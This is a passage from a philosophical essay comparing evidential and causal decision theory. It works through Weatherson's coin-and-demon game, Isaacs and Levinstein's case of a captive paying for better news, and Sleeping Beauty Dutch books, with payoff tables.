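Weatherson's own example is meant to avoid Ahmed's objection. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears her announcement and guesses how it landed. He wants to guess correctly, and before the game he made an almost perfect forecast of what she would announce after each result. The player's payoffs are in units of utility.

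| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "Up", since its worst result is better than the best result of "Down". The demon knows this. If he has forecast that she will also say "Up" after tails, he learns nothing from her announcement and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if she says something he didn't expect after either heads or tails. If he has forecast "Down" after tails, he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. Her expected payoffs after tails are therefore as follows.

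| | Demon forecast "Up" after tails | Demon forecast "Down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist expects the forecast to be right, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A player who follows the version of CDT that Gallow defends compares the sums of the two rows. Since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44, she says "Up". She then says "Up" after either result, the demon always guesses at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

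Among other versions of CDT, Weatherson lists some that agree with EDT here, some that permit either announcement, and one whose advice depends on what the player initially expects to do. The best-equilibrium version that Schwarz prefers also recommends "Down", since both announcements are ratifiable and "Down" is worth more. So the example doesn't show that EDT does worse than CDT in general.

An evidentialist could also complain that the setup is unfair to her. After tails, she gets the largest prize available. After heads, she says "Up", as Gallow's causalist does, but she gets 40 while the causalist gets an average of 220. She does worse here because the demon forecast what she would have said if the coin had landed tails. Weatherson has no reason to resist this complaint, since he is criticizing the practice of judging theories by average winnings, not EDT. To show how arbitrary that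 practice is, he changes the prize of 400. Neither theory's advice changes as long as this prize is above zero, but if it is below 60, the evidentialist does better on average.

### A dollar for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case with no exotic predictor and no later choice to guard against. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will torture him if it lands tails and release him if it lands heads. In each of two rounds in his cell, a light comes on. It has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 90% chance of being green if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will also be red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round. He now sees a red light, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

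If he is someone who doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, this could be the second round, and the light could be red only because he rigged it in the first. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails. For a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, which avoids a dispute about how to treat identical experiences, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his credence that he will be tortured falls to about 86.7%. An evidentialist who cares enough about torture therefore pays, although the coin has already landed and paying the dollar can't help him.

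Payers and non-payers face torture equally often. The evidentialist's only defence is that torture follows a smaller share of the red lights that payers see. This is true because payers cause extra red lights. It seems a poor defence, since John wants to avoid torture, not to improve that ratio. The unfairness reply fails too, because the coin gives everyone the same odds. An evidentialist could require choices to be ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein think this would plausibly change the advice, but they doubt the requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

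Memory loss also features in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" say that on waking she should be one-half confident of heads, and "thirders" say one-third. Vincent Conitzer published a Dutch book against evidentialists in this setting in 2015. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs one against causalists who are thirders, using a generalized version of the problem. An earlier Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock works against causalists who are halfers, and Korzukhin concludes that the two together make a Dutch book against CDT. He blames CDT for letting an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible.

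### How alike the losses are

| Case | Who does badly | Choices | What she loses | New information between choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | Causalist | One | 25 cents on average | None |
| Opt-Out | Causalist | Two | 20 cents for certain | None |
| Psycho Insurance | Causalist | Two | 50 cents for certain | Only her own first act |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Evidentialist | Two | A $2,000 fee for certain | The light, if she looks |
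| Weatherson's game | Evidentialist | One, after a coin toss | Nothing, but she wins 85 less on average | None after the toss |
| John's cell | Evidentialist | One, perhaps repeated | $1 or $2 for certain | None that he remembers |

The clearest difference between the two cases is that the agent in Wells's game gets new information, while the agent in the Opt-Out case learns nothing comparable between Monday and Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer excuse EDT's inconsistency over transparent boxes because once the agent has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them. The light in Wells's game has a similar effect, since it changes what buying the box would reveal.

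The mathematician I. J. Good argued that it is always rational to gather free evidence before making a decision, but the evidentialist pays $2,000 to avoid some. She can explain why her preferences would change if she looked, but a causalist will still find it strange that a light could lead anyone to pay $3,000 for a box that is free. Arntzenius argued that an agent who follows CDT, unlike one who follows EDT, can never foresee that she will regret her decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer seems to be a counterexample, since she regrets her purchase as soon as she has paid.

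Wells's evidentialist also differs from the buyer in the Adversarial Offer in that she cannot avoid the box. If she could leave at the start for free, she would, because paying the fee and taking the box loses her $1,000 on average. She would then miss an average gain of $1,000 but lose no money. The buyer is free to leave when she makes her losing purchase.

Critics of EDT have trouble constructing similar cases against it because an evidentialist who has accurate credences and can decline a bet for free won't normally choose an act that loses money on average for people in her position.

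John's dollar is the closest match, because he could have kept it and nobody predicted his choice. The case is harder to set up than a sale to a slightly predictable buyer, because it requires either memory loss or a twin, with both twins sure that they will choose alike. But his captors could charge more than $1. An evidentialist in John's place would pay any amount up to the value he puts on lowering his credence in torture from 90% to 86.7%, even though paying would not change how the coin landed.
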